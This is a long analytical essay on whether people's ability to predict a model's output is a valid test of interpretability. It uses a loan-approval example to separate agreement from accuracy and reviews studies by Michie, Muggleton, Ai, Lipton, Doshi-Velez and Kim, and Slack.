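# Is a Person's Ability to Reproduce a Model's Output a Valid Criterion of Interpretability?

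## Accuracy, agreement and what makes a criterion valid

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the quality that lets a person understand a model, and researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines it as the ability to explain something to a human in understandable terms, which leaves open how to check that the human has understood. One group of tests counts a model as interpretable if a person can work out for themselves what it will output. The main objection is that these tests don't measure whether the output is correct, so a model that is easy to follow but often wrong will pass.

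A predictive model takes a description of a case, the input, and returns a guess about something not yet known, the output. If a bank uses one for loans, the input is an application with the person's income, debts and payment history, and the output is yes or no. Real lenders do something similar. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO fits its models with logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted facts about the borrower, and that it cites interpretability as a reason.

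The ground truth is the correct answer for a case, whatever the model's output. Here it is yes for an applicant who would repay and no for one who would default. A real bank never finds this out about the people it turns away, but the example assumes that somebody knows it for everyone. An explanation is whatever a person receives to help them understand the model. It can be the model itself, if the model is short enough to print, such as a rule that approves anyone who earns at least £45,000 and has missed no more than two payments. It can also concern a single decision, such as a statement to a refused applicant on £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) discusses this second kind.

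### Three rates

In an exercise researchers call forward simulation, a loan officer reads an application and the explanation, then writes down what she expects the model's output to be before she sees it. Her agreement with the model, *s*, is the share of applicants for whom her guess matches the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The model's accuracy, *a*, is the share of applicants for whom its output matches the ground truth. Her guesses can also be scored as her own answers to the loan question, and *h* is the share of them that match the ground truth.

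A simulation test measures only *s*; Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the person must predict the model's output "regardless of the true output". Ordinary evaluation measures only *a* because, as Lipton points out, the usual metrics require only predictions and ground truth. Neither number alone determines *h*, but together they limit its range. For a yes/no question, we can find these limits by counting four kinds of applicant. Let *b* be the share of applicants for whom the model is right and the officer correctly predicts its output.

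| Model's output | Officer's guess about the model | Her guess as an answer | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | matches | right | *b* |
| right | differs | wrong | *a* − *b* |
| wrong | matches | wrong | *s* − *b* |
| wrong | differs | right | 1 − *a* − *s* + *b* |

The bottom row looks odd at first. There are only two possible answers, so an officer who fails to foresee a wrong output lands on the truth. Adding the two rows in which her answer is right gives

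*h* = 1 − *a* − *s* + 2*b*.

No share in the table can be negative. So *b* is at most the smaller of *a* and *s*, and at least *a* + *s* − 1, or zero if that number is negative. Putting the largest *b* into the formula makes *h* equal to 1 minus the gap between *a* and *s*. The smallest *b* makes it *a* + *s* − 1, or the same number with its sign reversed. In one line:

*h* lies in the range |*a* + *s* − 1| ≤ *h* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *s*|.

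Suppose a poor model is right about 60 of 100 applicants, and the officer correctly predicts its output for 98, so *a* = 0.60 and *s* = 0.98. If both her misses are on applicants the model judged correctly, she is right about 58. If both are on applicants the model got wrong, she is right about 62. Her *h* is therefore between 0.58 and 0.62, so her answers are only somewhat better than a coin toss despite her almost perfect simulation score.

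A second model is good, but she predicts its output badly. It is right about 95 applicants, and she predicts its output correctly for 70, so *a* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.70. If all 30 of her mispredictions fall among the model's 95 correct outputs, she gets 65 answers right. If five of them fall on the model's five mistakes, she gets 75 right. So *h* is between 0.65 and 0.75. Her worst result with this model is better than her best result with the poor one, although her agreement is 28 percentage points lower. Ranking the two models by *s* therefore reverses their order by *h*.

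When *s* = 1 the two limits meet, and *h* = *a*. A perfect simulator has exactly the model's accuracy, because she reproduces every one of its mistakes. The only way for *h* to rise above *a* is for the officer to mispredict the model in the right places, and a simulation test marks her down each time she does. (With more than two possible answers, a guess that differs from a wrong output may itself be wrong. The upper limit still holds, the lower one becomes *a* + *s* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger, and *s* = 1 still forces *h* = *a*.)

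Researchers in rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained neural network into readable rules, encountered the same distinction years ago. They call the match between the rules and the network "fidelity" and the match between the rules and the truth "accuracy". *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) restates Zhou's 2004 argument that wherever the network errs, the interpreter must choose between making the rules copy the network and making them give the correct answer. When the loan officer takes the place of the rules, fidelity is *s* and accuracy is *h*.

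Zhou advises choosing between accuracy and fidelity according to what the rules are for, rather than compromising between them, and Bewley endorses this. Only accuracy matters if the rules will replace the network, and only fidelity matters if the network stays in use and the rules are meant to help people understand it. In the second case, rules that outperform the network are a bad sign, because they can hide its weaknesses. This is a fairly strong defence of ignoring the ground truth, but only when the rules are meant to explain the network. A later survey, *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), also lists accuracy and fidelity separately, and adds comprehensibility, measured by the number and length of the rules.

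### Definition, condition or proxy

Human replicability is a person's ability to reproduce a model's output. Someone who proposes it as a criterion of interpretability could be making any of several claims, and an argument that refutes one may not refute another.

Proponents of the criterion could be defining "interpretable". Lipton describes a similar sense of transparency, in which a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. A stipulated definition is hard to refute. One can show that it departs from ordinary usage or that it is useless, and Lipton asks only that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability first fix a specific definition. The poor loan model is therefore not automatically a counterexample. A defender can reply that "interpretable" and "accurate" mean different things, much as a letter can be legible and full of lies. The objector then has to add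 the premise that people want interpretability for some purpose, and that a legible but wrong model does not serve it.

A weaker claim is that replicability is a necessary or a sufficient condition of interpretability, and a single counterexample would refute either version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example that being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

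High agreement does not by itself amount to understanding. If a model approves 98 of every 100 applicants, an officer who writes "yes" every time reaches *s* = 0.98 without knowing anything about how the model works. This is a good reason to run the same test without the explanation and compare the results. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether replicability is necessary for interpretability. If a model consists of 400 short, clear rules, an officer might know what pushes an application towards refusal and still be unable to work through them all by hand. Some people would call that model interpretable, but Lipton accepts that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

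Finally, replicability may be a proxy, something one measures because one cannot measure the thing of interest. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take this vocabulary from the social sciences. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Its operationalization is the procedure that infers it from things people can observe, and the simplest procedure uses a single observable property, such as income, as a proxy. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a latent property and how well people simulate, follow or debug a model as separate, measurable outcomes. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) calls simulatability a "measurable proxy" for a person's capacity to contemplate a whole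 model. One author can therefore define interpretability by roughly the same test that another uses only to measure it.

A proxy can be useful despite counterexamples. Income is a usable guide to socioeconomic status for many purposes, even though some wealthy people have almost no income in a given year. A proxy has to vary closely enough with the construct over the range of cases where people rely on it. Whether it does is an empirical question, which measuring the proxy carefully doesn't answer. Jacobs and Wallach cite the British benefits system Universal Credit, which calculated a claimant's monthly income from a rolling one-month window. Someone whose £1,000 wages arrived on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Both payments were real, but the error lay in treating their total as a monthly wage. Jacobs and Wallach warn that people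 who treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing tend to miss such errors.

The same doubt applies to an agreement of 0.98. It may measure perfectly how well the officer predicts the model and still be a poor guide to what her employer hoped to learn. Doshi-Velez and Kim list which proxies suit which real tasks as an open question.

### Valid for which purpose

The standard for validity therefore differs across the three claims. A definition should capture what people mean by the word, or at least be explicit and useful. A condition should have no exceptions, and a proxy should track its target. Usefulness and tracking both depend on a purpose, and much of the literature now accepts that an explanation can't be judged without one. Buchholz states the general principle that a method of explanation is suitable if it serves a given goal, for a given audience, on a given topic.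 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) likewise denies that a neural network has a single correct explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues observe that, in the loan case, a regulator asking why the bank refused one applicant may need something quite different from what a data scientist needs to find a bug. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the concrete decisions it makes possible.

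Four purposes matter for the dispute over replicability.

A mortgage broker wants to predict which clients the bank's model will turn down. She has to take the model as it is, so foreseeing its mistakes matters as much to her as foreseeing its correct decisions. Agreement with the model directly measures how well she can do this, so the objection about accuracy does not apply.

Agreement, *s*, reveals much less about whether a person can catch the model's errors. Suppose an officer predicts every output of the 60-per-cent model. Her agreement is 1 whether she recognises all 40 mistakes as mistakes or none of them. A slightly extended version of a case from Buchholz shows how this can happen. A bank refuses Anne a loan because her application contains transposed digits in her salary. An officer who applies the model's rule to the same form will also refuse the loan, and can do so without noticing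 that the salary is wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue, however, that people who can see a model's reasoning can check whether it is sound. A loan officer who knows the rule by heart may notice that it ignores something she knows to be important. But noticing this takes knowledge about borrowers, which the simulation test does not examine. Measuring how well she catches errors requires counting both the wrong outputs she rejects and the right ones she rejects by mistake.

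**Deciding well.** The relevant figure here is the accuracy of the officer's final decisions with the model, compared with her accuracy without it and with the model's own. None of these need equal *h*. If she gets 75 of 100 applicants right unaided, she will get 15 fewer right by faithfully copying the 60-per-cent model. With the 95-per-cent model, she could accept every output and be right 95 times, even though working out the outputs herself would leave her with 75 at best. Her failure to reproduce that model therefore does no harm. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) sets three separate requirements: the model must predict well, the interpretation must reflect how the model actually reaches its outputs, and the result must be useful to a particular audience for a particular task. Success on one of these does not make up for failure on another.

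**Learning from it.** Sometimes the aim is for people to get better at the task themselves and to stay better once the model is gone. Orgad and colleagues mention models that exceed human expertise, where interpretation becomes a way to pass knowledge back to people. Here *h* matters most, because an officer without the model has only her own answers. Replicability also looks better here than it did in the worked cases, provided that somebody has checked the model's accuracy. If *a* = 0.95 and *s* = 0.98, her *h* cannot fall below 0.93. Whether she has gained anything depends on how accurate she was before, since an officer who was already right about 97 applicants in 100 has nothing to gain by copying a model that is right about 95. In 2017 Dhurandhar and colleagues expressed that before-and-after comparison as a ratio, δ (delta), which is the learner's error after receiving the information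 divided by the error before.

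## Michie's 1988 criterion of improved human performance

The comparison behind δ dates back to 1988, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed three increasingly strict criteria for learning systems. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than people who have studied only the training data. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the criteria this way and reports the first attempt to test the third one on people.

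The criterion is demanding because it compares people who learn from the machine's output with people who study the training data themselves. Suppose a bank gives a trainee loan officer a hundred old applications and tells her who repaid. She will learn something from these alone. If a machine extracts a rule from the same applications, the rule meets the criterion only if trainees who read it judge new applicants better than trainees who read the applications. Being able to recite the rule is not enough, so the criterion seems to avoid the objection that a readable but wrong model would pass.

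Michie also thought that the brain's limits on memory and computation restrict which programs a person can take in. He called the range within those limits the human window. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out that a machine can represent its knowledge internally in any way, provided it can communicate the "how" and "why" in a form that fits the window.

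Later authors disagree about whose performance has to improve. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) interprets the criterion as requiring better "joint performance", which a person could achieve by relying on the machine without learning anything. Muggleton and colleagues require the person to improve, and the experiments that followed used their interpretation.

### How the person dropped out of the definition

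Michie treated predictive accuracy and comprehensibility as two independent measures of a learning system. Researchers could easily measure accuracy but had no agreed way to measure comprehensibility. Muggleton and colleagues argue that definitions of machine learning in the 1990s therefore tended to keep only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. In slides on the same work, they give Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition as the example.

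The wording of that definition is broader. As Riddle (1998) gives it in lecture notes, a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some performance measure, improves with experience. The definition doesn't mention predictive accuracy, so one could choose teaching as the task and the pupils' exam results as the measure. Researchers narrowed it in practice by using the measure they already had.

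### A comprehension test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues took their measure of comprehensibility from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. In place of the passage, they use a program in Prolog, a language that expresses knowledge as facts and rules. They work in inductive logic programming, where researchers build systems that learn such rules from examples. The small program they give as an illustration has five lines.

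| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).` | X has relation p to Y if X has relation p1 to some Z, and that Z has relation p1 to Y |
| `p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).` | X has relation p1 to Y if X is Y's father |
| `p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).` | X has relation p1 to Y if X is Y's mother |
| `father(john,mary).` | John is Mary's father |
| `mother(mary,harry).` | Mary is Harry's mother |

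The question is whether p(john,harry) is true. The first line requires a person who links John to Harry, and Mary is the only candidate. John has relation p1 to Mary because he is her father, and Mary has relation p1 to Harry because she is his mother, so the answer is yes. A reader may notice that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", but can answer correctly without noticing.

The paper defines three quantities, using S for a population of people, P for a program, E for a set of examples, and M(E) for the program that a learning algorithm M produces from E.

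- Comprehensibility, C(S,P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new material, sampled at random from the program's domain, after brief study and without further sight of P.
- Unaided comprehension, C(S,E), is their mean accuracy on new material after brief study of the examples, when the definition behind the examples is hidden from them.
- Machine-aided comprehension, C(S,M(E)), is their mean accuracy on new material from the hidden definition's domain after brief study of the learned program.

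A system is ultra-strong, for that population and that task, if C(S,M(E)) is greater than C(S,E).

### Two experiments with students

The first experiment tested what makes a program easy to follow. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Each worked through four programs, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2" and two-letter codes for the people. Each student received two of the programs with an extra relation meaning "parent", which shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. The researchers also asked the students to give each program a meaningful name, either before or after the questions.

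Average scores were higher with familiar words on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. The extra relation did not help in general. Even for great-grandparent, the benefit was marginal (p = 0.09), in the group that saw coded words and named the program last. The clearest difference was between students who named a program correctly and those who named it wrongly.

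| Program | Mean score out of 7, correct name | Mean score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Only 32 of the 78 students named the ancestor program correctly. Its definition refers to itself, and it also came last, when they may have been tired.

The link between names and scores makes it harder to tell what the test measures. A student who recognises "grandparent" can stop tracing rules and read the answers off the family tree. That works because the program agrees with what she already knows. If one of its rules had been missing, she might well have overlooked the gap and described the family correctly instead of giving the program's output. The procedure also departed from the definition, because the program appeared again on the page with the first question, so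 students did not need to remember it for at least part of the test.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 Osnabrück undergraduates with a good background in Prolog and logic. They read a story about a chemistry laboratory with 21 observations of two kinds of reaction, q1 and q2, each turning one substance into another. They also saw ten test results, each stating whether a pair of substances was "exothermic". The chemistry was fictitious, and the task had the same logical structure as the earlier grandparent problem. A pair counted as exothermic if two reactions in a row led from the first substance to the second. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned this as four rules, one for each combination of q1 and q2.

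The researchers asked 22 of the students to find the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote an answer, and one was right. The researchers excluded that student, who had full marks throughout, from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the comprehension test. They then read Metagol's rules, took an equivalent test and averaged 5.24, a significant rise (p < 0.001). Practice may explain some of the rise, because the two tests had the same form, but it can't explain most of it. The 21 participants who had done an unrelated task instead of looking for the rule averaged 4.33 after reading the rules.

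These students could therefore apply a relational rule that almost none of them could learn from the examples. The result is narrow, however, because every participant had known the concept since childhood and had trouble learning it only because it was disguised. They were also trained in the language of the explanation, and even with the explanation they got between a quarter and two-fifths of the questions wrong.

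### Agreement or accuracy

A student who applies Metagol's rules to a new pair of substances is simulating Metagol's program. The answer key determines whether her score measures agreement with the program or accuracy.

For C(S,P), students' answers are scored against the program itself. Muggleton and colleagues call the result accuracy, but it is the loan officer's *s*, her agreement with the model. The whole first experiment was scored this way, since the researchers wrote the programs and there was no hidden concept to get wrong. For C(S,E), the students have no program to copy, and their answers are scored against the hidden concept, which gives *h*, the accuracy of their own answers. C(S,M(E)) is also *h*, because the students study the program but are still scored against the hidden concept.

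In the second experiment the two keys were identical, because Metagol had recovered the concept exactly. The model's accuracy *a* was therefore 1, which reduces both limits on *h* to *s*. The score of 5.24 measures both agreement with the program and accuracy on the concept, so it can't show what happens when the two differ. The paper concedes only that its hypothesis will hold "when Machine Learning is effective".

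One student's wrong answer shows how far they can diverge. Participant 314 wrote a single rule, which covers q2 followed by q1. In the family version, where q2 is "mother" and q1 is "father", this rule picks out only paternal grandmothers. Suppose Metagol had returned that rule and a student had applied it perfectly to the seven grandparent questions from the first experiment.

| Question | Hidden concept | Faulty rule |
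|---|---|---|
| Does the relation hold from Bill to Bob? | yes | no |
| From Jake to Harry? | yes | no |
| From Bob to Bill? | no | no |
| From Mary to Jo? | yes | yes |
| From John to Sam? | yes | no |
| Who has the relation to Bob? | Bill and Alice | Alice |
| To whom does John have it? | Sam and Jo | nobody |

She scores seven out of seven if her answers are marked against the rule, and two out of seven if they are marked against the concept. The rule would therefore get full marks on a test of human replicability. Michie's criterion uses the second score, but even that is slightly above 1.76, the average for the students who had only the examples. A rule that gets five of the seven questions wrong would nominally have beaten unaided study.

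The criterion scores people against the ground truth, but it does not require the machine to be right. The machine's output only has to help a particular group of people more than the raw examples do. A poor rule can therefore pass if people do badly with the examples alone, but it would fail if they already do well, because copying it would lower their scores.

It can also reject a good model, such as the 95-per-cent loan model, which the officer could use well but not reproduce. That model would pass under the "joint performance" reading. Muggleton and colleagues take the program away before the test, so their criterion measures how well people learn from a model rather than how well they work with one.

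### Correct explanations that did harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the explanatory effect of a learned theory as machine-explained comprehension minus unaided comprehension. The theory is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

They began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three groups of people, partly, they suspected, because the adults already knew how to play. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule, for example, is to choose a move that leaves you with two open pairs and your opponent with none. (A pair is two marks in a line whose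 third square is empty.)

Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and was then tested on rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone saw which moves were correct, and half also saw MIPlain's explanations in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 crowdworkers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference. For wins in two, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). For wins in three, the two groups started at the same level, and the group with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). A student sample was too small to support any conclusion because the group without explanations had only two people.

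Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two bounds. The first is on applying a rule, which can't help if working through it in one's head takes at least as much effort as solving the problem from basic knowledge. This fits the one-move case. The second is on learning the rule. They treat the learner as searching through all the programs that the rule might be. If a program has *n* clauses, each clause follows one of *m* templates with up to *j* conditions, and *p* relations are available to fill the slots, there are (*m* × *p*ʲ⁺¹)ⁿ possible programs. With their values of *m* = 4, *j* = 2 and *p* = 2, two clauses allow 32² = 1,024 programs. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, which allows 32⁷, or about 34 billion.

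They put the crowdworkers' limit at two clauses and the students' at four, based on the participants' own written descriptions of their strategies. The theory was therefore partly fitted to the trial it explains, and the limits can't be taken as constants of human memory.

The finding of harm matters more here than the formula. The three-move rule described winning play, but people did worse after studying it, apparently because they had absorbed only part of it. This is the opposite problem from a model that is readable but wrong. The explanation would have passed a test of accuracy, whereas a test of whether people could carry out the rule might have exposed the problem in advance. Human replicability is therefore arguably a necessary condition for explanations used in teaching, though the paternal-grandmother rule shows that it is not sufficient.

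### Trials since 2021

Other researchers have since taught grandmasters chess concepts taken from a neural network, but the later trials in Michie's tradition have produced weaker results than the 2018 trial.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to sort fruit by weight with a balance scale. They analysed 79 of 124 crowdworkers, those with middling scores on a reasoning test. Half learned to merge two sorted rows before they learned to sort, and half learned in the opposite order. Within each half, some received explanations of merging generated from machine-learned rules. Learning to merge first significantly raised sorting scores (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores.

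The trial did find a change in method. The researchers recorded which fruits each person compared and matched the sequence against 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method that splits the items around a chosen one, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Answers produced this way scored higher than the group's other answers. A comparison of outputs would miss the method a person used, because every correct sorting method gives the same final order. A person can therefore match a program's output on every case while using a completely different procedure.

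In the most recent trial, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, asked whether language models could write the explanations, which had previously required experts. Participants had to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, ideally one that would rule out half of the remaining possible faulty gates whatever the result. They then tried the same strategy to find blockages in water pipes and to search an ordered list. Their score was the information their chosen test would yield, as a share of what the best available test would yield, so it did not depend on agreement with any model.

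Of the 144 people analysed, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received explanations that language models had written from learned logic programs, and 42 received short explanations written by an expert. The pre-registered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on circuits, pipes or lists. In a later, exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, those who received the expert's explanations did better on circuits than those who learned from examples alone (p = 0.046), but those who received the language models' explanations did not. This is weak evidence, because the subgroup was chosen after the main test had found no significant difference. The language models also dated from early 2025, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

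Ai and colleagues list the sorting trial among earlier demonstrations of ultra-strong learning, which overstates its result, since explanations did not raise scores. Their own trial gives a reason not to substitute language models for human pupils. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the kind of hand-made templates used in the game and sorting trials, because they rewarded depth and detail. But people who read the machine-written explanations learned no more than people who had only the examples.

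## 2016 to 2019, interpretability as reproducing the output

Researchers in Michie's tradition marked people's answers against the truth. Between 2016 and 2019, others proposed definitions and tests under which a model is interpretable if a person can work out what it will output, whether or not the output is correct. Later authors often quote these papers together, although the papers don't all make the same claim.

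### What the definitions require

Lipton uses the term simulatability for a strict notion of transparency, in which a person can contemplate a whole model at once. This requires that the person be able to take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

She has the parameters in front of her, so she doesn't need to memorise them. But she may still fail because the model is too large or a single computation is too long, and Lipton points out that a model's size can grow much faster than the length of a computation. In logistic regression the two grow together, because each extra fact about an applicant adds one weight and one multiplication. A decision tree with ten levels of yes/no questions and every branch filled contains 1,023 questions, but any one applicant answers only ten of them. With twenty levels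 it contains over a million, and an applicant answers only twenty. A loan officer could run an application through that larger tree in a few minutes without understanding the bank's policy as a whole. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and one on the computation for a single case.

He doesn't define "reasonable", which he calls subjective, but he says the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute. He doesn't count even linear models as interpretable in themselves, because any model can grow too large to follow.

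Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, define a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They limit this definition to their own paper. Their method, MMD-critic, summarises a large dataset by picking out a few typical examples (prototypes) and a few that the prototypes represent badly (criticisms). In a pilot study, four men looked at pictures of six kinds of one animal, such as red fox and kit fox, and said which kind a new picture showed. Each did this with four different sets of pictures.

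| What the participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| The full set of images | 56% | 1.86 |

The pilot had four participants, which is too few to establish anything. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed the number of participants among his questions about it. The results still illustrate a gap in the definition, which doesn't specify how to weigh "correctly" against "efficiently". Participants were most often right with prototypes and criticisms but fastest with prototypes alone.

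MMD-critic selects pictures, and the participants had to name the animal, so the researchers marked their answers against the animal's true group, not against any model's guess. In the terms of the loan example, they measured *h*, although their definition describes *s*.

The definition became popular in a different form. In the *Interpretability* chapter of his online textbook, Molnar credits Kim and colleagues with the idea that interpretability is "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result". This version is no longer restricted to a single paper, and it turns a yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. It also drops the efficiency requirement, so a person who needs a week for each case could now qualify. Molnar replaces "correctly" with "consistently", which is probably harmless, although consistent predictions can still be wrong.

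Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed simulation as one way to evaluate explanations, not as a definition of interpretability. They placed it in the middle of three levels of evaluation in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, an earlier version of their better-known paper.

At the top level, called application-grounded, researchers test the explanation on the real task with the people who do it, such as doctors making diagnoses. They compare how much it helps with how much explanations written by people help. At the human-grounded level, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. This is cheaper and suits researchers studying the quality of explanations in general. At the functionally-grounded level, researchers measure a formal property without human subjects, such as the size of a decision tree, ideally after human experiments have confirmed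 that the property matters.

Forward simulation is one of three tasks at the middle level. In the second, people choose the better of two explanations. In the third, counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow "related variants", and later researchers have mostly used one in which people see the changed input and predict the new output.

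They deliberately left out the ground truth because they wanted a measure at this level to depend only on the quality of the explanation. They recommended this measure for cases without a specific end goal. When the goal is to find errors, they wanted researchers to test whether people find errors.

### The case for the criterion

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers would declare a class of models interpretable and then look for the best model within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such judgments were often reasonable, but the judgments could not settle whether every model in the class was equally interpretable, or how to compare a model that uses few facts about each case with one that uses few example cases.

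A simulation test can settle which form of explanation best helps people predict a model's output, at least for the task it sets. A bank could give one group of officers a list of rules, another a table of weights, and a third a dozen typical applicants with the model's decision on each. Each group would then predict the model's output for the same new applicants, so the percentages they got right could be compared directly.

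The criterion also makes claims about interpretability falsifiable. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, sought "concrete, falsifiable notions of interpretability" because papers used the word in different senses and rarely tested their claims on people. If officers who have a supposedly interpretable tree in front of them predict its output no better than by guessing, that is evidence against the claim that it is interpretable.

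Finally, the score depends on performance rather than on how clear the explanation feels. An officer may find a paragraph about the model clear and still be unable to predict what the model will do with the next application. In the circuit trial of 2025, language models acting as judges preferred long, detailed explanations that did not help human readers. People's own ratings might mislead in the same way.

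Recruiting people to get these advantages costs money. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets, which took more than 14,000 model evaluations, too many to run a human study for each. They used structural proxies such as tree size instead, and declined to rank different kinds of model by interpretability because, they said, no consistent and objective comparison exists. But they still labelled decision trees and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) as simulatable. That label covers a whole class of models, and Lipton had warned that some trees are far too large to simulate.

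### A test on 930 people

Slack and colleagues applied the criterion to decision trees, logistic regression and small neural networks. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each person saw one model of each kind. For each model, they first worked out the output for a given input, then answered a "what if" question about the output after a small change to one of the input numbers.

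The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other models, people followed written instructions on which numbers to multiply, which to add and where to write the results, so they needed only arithmetic and a calculator. For the what-if question, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the small change altered the output half the time, so guessing would give the right answer about half the time on either question.

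| Model | Simulation correct | What-if correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Trees did significantly better than logistic regression and neural networks on both the simulation and what-if questions. Logistic regression did significantly better than the networks only on the what-if question. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks. They conclude that the trees and logistic regressions qualify but the networks do not, because people answered only 54 per cent of the what-if questions about the networks correctly, which was indistinguishable from guessing.

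People who guess between two answers are right half the time, so the share of correct answers can overstate how many people could simulate a model. Suppose a share *k* of people work out the answer and everyone else guesses. Then the share who answer correctly is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which gives *k* = 2*s* − 1. On that assumption, about 54 per cent of people could simulate the trees, 27 per cent the logistic regressions and 20 per cent the networks. These estimates are rough, because people who make a mistake in the calculation aren't guessing, but they suggest that most participants could not reliably simulate a logistic regression with at most five inputs, even with step-by-step instructions.

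The researchers also wanted a measure that would predict these scores without a human study. They counted the operations a model performs on one input, including comparisons, arithmetic and fetching numbers from memory. In their example tree, each question takes three operations and the end of the path takes two more, so an input that reaches an answer after five questions takes 17 operations and one that reaches it after ten takes 32. The count therefore corresponds to Lipton's length of computation and does not depend on the size of the rest of the tree.

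As the count rose, people took longer, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model, a qualification the paper's abstract omits. Slack and colleagues cite a similar result from Lage and colleagues. Across six studies with 900 people in total, more complex rules slowed participants down without significantly affecting their accuracy. Perhaps people with enough time make up for a long calculation by working longer.

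Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study needed that many, so the failures could come from the length of the calculation or from something about networks.

A plain count also treats all operations as equally hard for a person. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* used 334 survey responses, in which people chose the output or described the behaviour of a mathematical formula from four options. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them, and fitted this equation to the result, as a percentage:

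79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5*n*ₒ − 3.4*n*ₙₐₒ − 4.5*n*ₙₐₒ꜀

Here ℓ is the total number of symbols, *n*ₒ the number of operations, *n*ₙₐₒ the number that go beyond basic arithmetic, such as cosines, and *n*ₙₐₒ꜀ the number of times one of these acts directly on another. Adding a number to the formula adds two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the cosine of something adds one symbol and one operation beyond arithmetic, which lowers the score by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the cosine acts directly on a square root. The fit explains about half the variation. Because the score includes confidence, it also measures the feeling of clarity that a simulation test was supposed to leave out.

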